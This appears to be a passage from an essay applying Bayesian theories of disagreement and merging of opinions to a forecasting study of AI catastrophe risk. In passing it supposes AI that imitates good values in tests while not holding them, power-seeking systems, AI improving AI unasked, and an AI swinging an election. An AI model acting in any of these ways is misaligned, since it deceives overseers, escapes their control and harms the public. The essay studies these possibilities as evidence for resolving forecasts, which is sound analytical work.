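In *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, Nielsen and Stewart work out when shared evidence makes two people disagree more. In their example, two polling experts forecast an election between two parties, each of which has two possible candidates. One expert gives the first party a 42% chance and the other gives it 58%. Both then learn who won the primaries. The first expert thinks the first party picked its weaker candidate and the other party picked its stronger one, and lowers the estimate to 33%. The second thinks the first party picked the strongest of the four candidates,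 and raises the estimate to 67%. Neither has made a mistake. Estimates move apart like this whenever the person with the lower estimate considers the evidence less probable if the claim is true than if it is false, and the person with the higher estimate considers it more probable. Mira and Olaf converged because Mira, who had the lower estimate, was the one who took the finding as bad news.

Disagreements of this kind can be tested further, just as the astronomers could test their predictions of extra planets by looking for them. They found Neptune where the calculations put it, but never found Vulcan. If Zoe is right that a finding would show evaluation working, developers should respond to it by withdrawing or fixing the system. If they release it anyway, she loses her reason for being reassured. The organisers could have asked separately about findings that lead developers to hold back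 a system and findings that do not, and Zoe and Xander might well have agreed about both.

### When shared evidence brings opinions together

In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem that seems to guarantee an end to disputes like this one. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* contrasts it with Aumann's. Aumann considered people who start with the same prior and have different information, while Blackwell and Dubins considered people who start with different priors and see the same information. Both people revise their probabilities by Bayes' rule. The theorem also requires that:

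- they see the same evidence, which keeps accumulating without end;
- the evidence eventually settles every question they are asking;
- neither gives zero probability to anything that the other considers possible.

Each person can then be certain (with probability 1) that their forecasts of all future events will grow arbitrarily close.

A simulation shows that opinions can merge slowly even in an easy case. Two people watch the same coin, which lands heads 65% of the time. The skeptic initially gives heads an 11% chance, and the optimist gives it 89%. Because the coin's bias is fixed, a related theorem explains why their opinions converge. After 600 tosses, their probabilities for the next toss differ by about one percentage point, but they still give probabilities 23 points apart to some event in the long run of future tosses.

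The AI dispute meets some of these conditions better than others. Most of the important evidence is public, so both sides can see it. Nobody gave catastrophe a probability of zero, but the third condition covers every possible course of events, so this does not prove that they met it. Nielsen and Stewart argue that rationality does not require people to meet it. People who do meet it may still start very far apart. To reach 20%, a skeptic who starts at one in a million would need about 18 independent pieces of evidence, each twice as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. The median skeptic would need about eight.

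Of the theorem's conditions, the endless supply of evidence is the one that clearly fails, because advanced AI will arrive only once. The theorem also does not imply that opinions will be closer by 2030, or by any other date before the outcome. People alive in 2100 will agree about whether a catastrophe has happened because they will know the outcome, not because of the theorem.

Even unlimited evidence might not settle what explains it. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, study people who are slightly unsure what their evidence means. Suppose that inspectors find nuclear residue at three sites in a country. This looks like proof of a secret weapons programme. If they then find residue everywhere they look, a sensible person starts to doubt the detector. Two people who give such doubts different weight can agree perfectly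 about how often the detector will go off and still disagree about whether there is a weapons programme. For every standard model of learning, Acemoglu and colleagues show that a tiny amount of doubt can leave both people nearly certain that their disagreement will last. Whether doubt has this effect depends on how much probability people give to extreme surprises.

Tests of AI systems have the same weakness. Dean, a skeptic, and Stella, a concerned participant, might agree that AI behaves well in 999 tests out of 1,000 and still disagree about whether it has learned human values or only imitates them. More tests of the same kind would make them surer of the number without resolving that disagreement. To help resolve it, a test would have to put the AI in a situation where imitation and real concern for people lead to different behaviour. Tools for examining how a system reaches its decisions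 might also reveal more than watching its behaviour alone, and they are the sort of new instrument that Laudan and Leplin had in mind.

### The case that evidence could settle much more

The 2023 results may make the evidence look weaker than it is. The questions covered less than a tenth of the time between 2023 and 2100. Participants also considered one answer at a time, but by 2030 they will have seen dozens of answers. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that better questions may exist.

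The wording of the questions clearly mattered, because several that touched on instrumental convergence had very different results. The one about four published examples scored zero, and Wesley complained that the forecast was "essentially meaningless" because everything depended on who was judging. The question about developers shutting down a power-seeking system had a little value for both groups, and the one about the evaluators' findings was among the best in the study. If changing the test for one idea can make that much difference, some of the other questions that scored zero may also have been poor tests of good ideas.

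Some pairs of people had much better cruxes than the medians suggest. The evaluators' findings would remove about 5% of the median pair's disagreement, but 23% of the disagreement between Riley and Flint. Riley gave a finding a 55% chance and Flint gave it 1%. If the evaluators find nothing, Riley's estimate of the risk would drop from 30% to about 24%, while Flint's would stay at 1.1%. The answer to the question about AI that improves AI without being asked would remove 22% of the disagreement between Pascal and Ash. Pascal gave a yes a 75% chance and Ash gave it 10%. Most of each pair's disagreement would remain, and with 121 pairs and 37 questions some high scores will be due to chance. But these reductions are far larger than one would expect if evidence could not affect the dispute.

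Many skeptics also said what would change their estimates. Besides the evaluators' findings, one example was an AI deliberately swinging a democratic election on its own, which would raise the median skeptic's estimate about tenfold. These answers suggest that the skeptics don't plan to explain away whatever happens. They wanted demonstrations rather than theory, and such demonstrations could occur before 2100.

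Reassuring evidence would change minds much more slowly than alarming evidence. In the earlier example, two strong, alarming findings could take the median skeptic above 10%. If the evaluators find nothing by 2030, the median concerned participant's estimate falls only from 25% to 22.8%. At that rate, bringing someone from 20% down to 0.12% would take about 44 independent results like this one. Real results are not independent, and the medians come from different people, so 44 is only a rough guide. Still, if AI is as dangerous as the concerned group fears, a few clear demonstrations could end most of the dispute, whereas if the skeptics are right, ending it could take decades of nothing going wrong.
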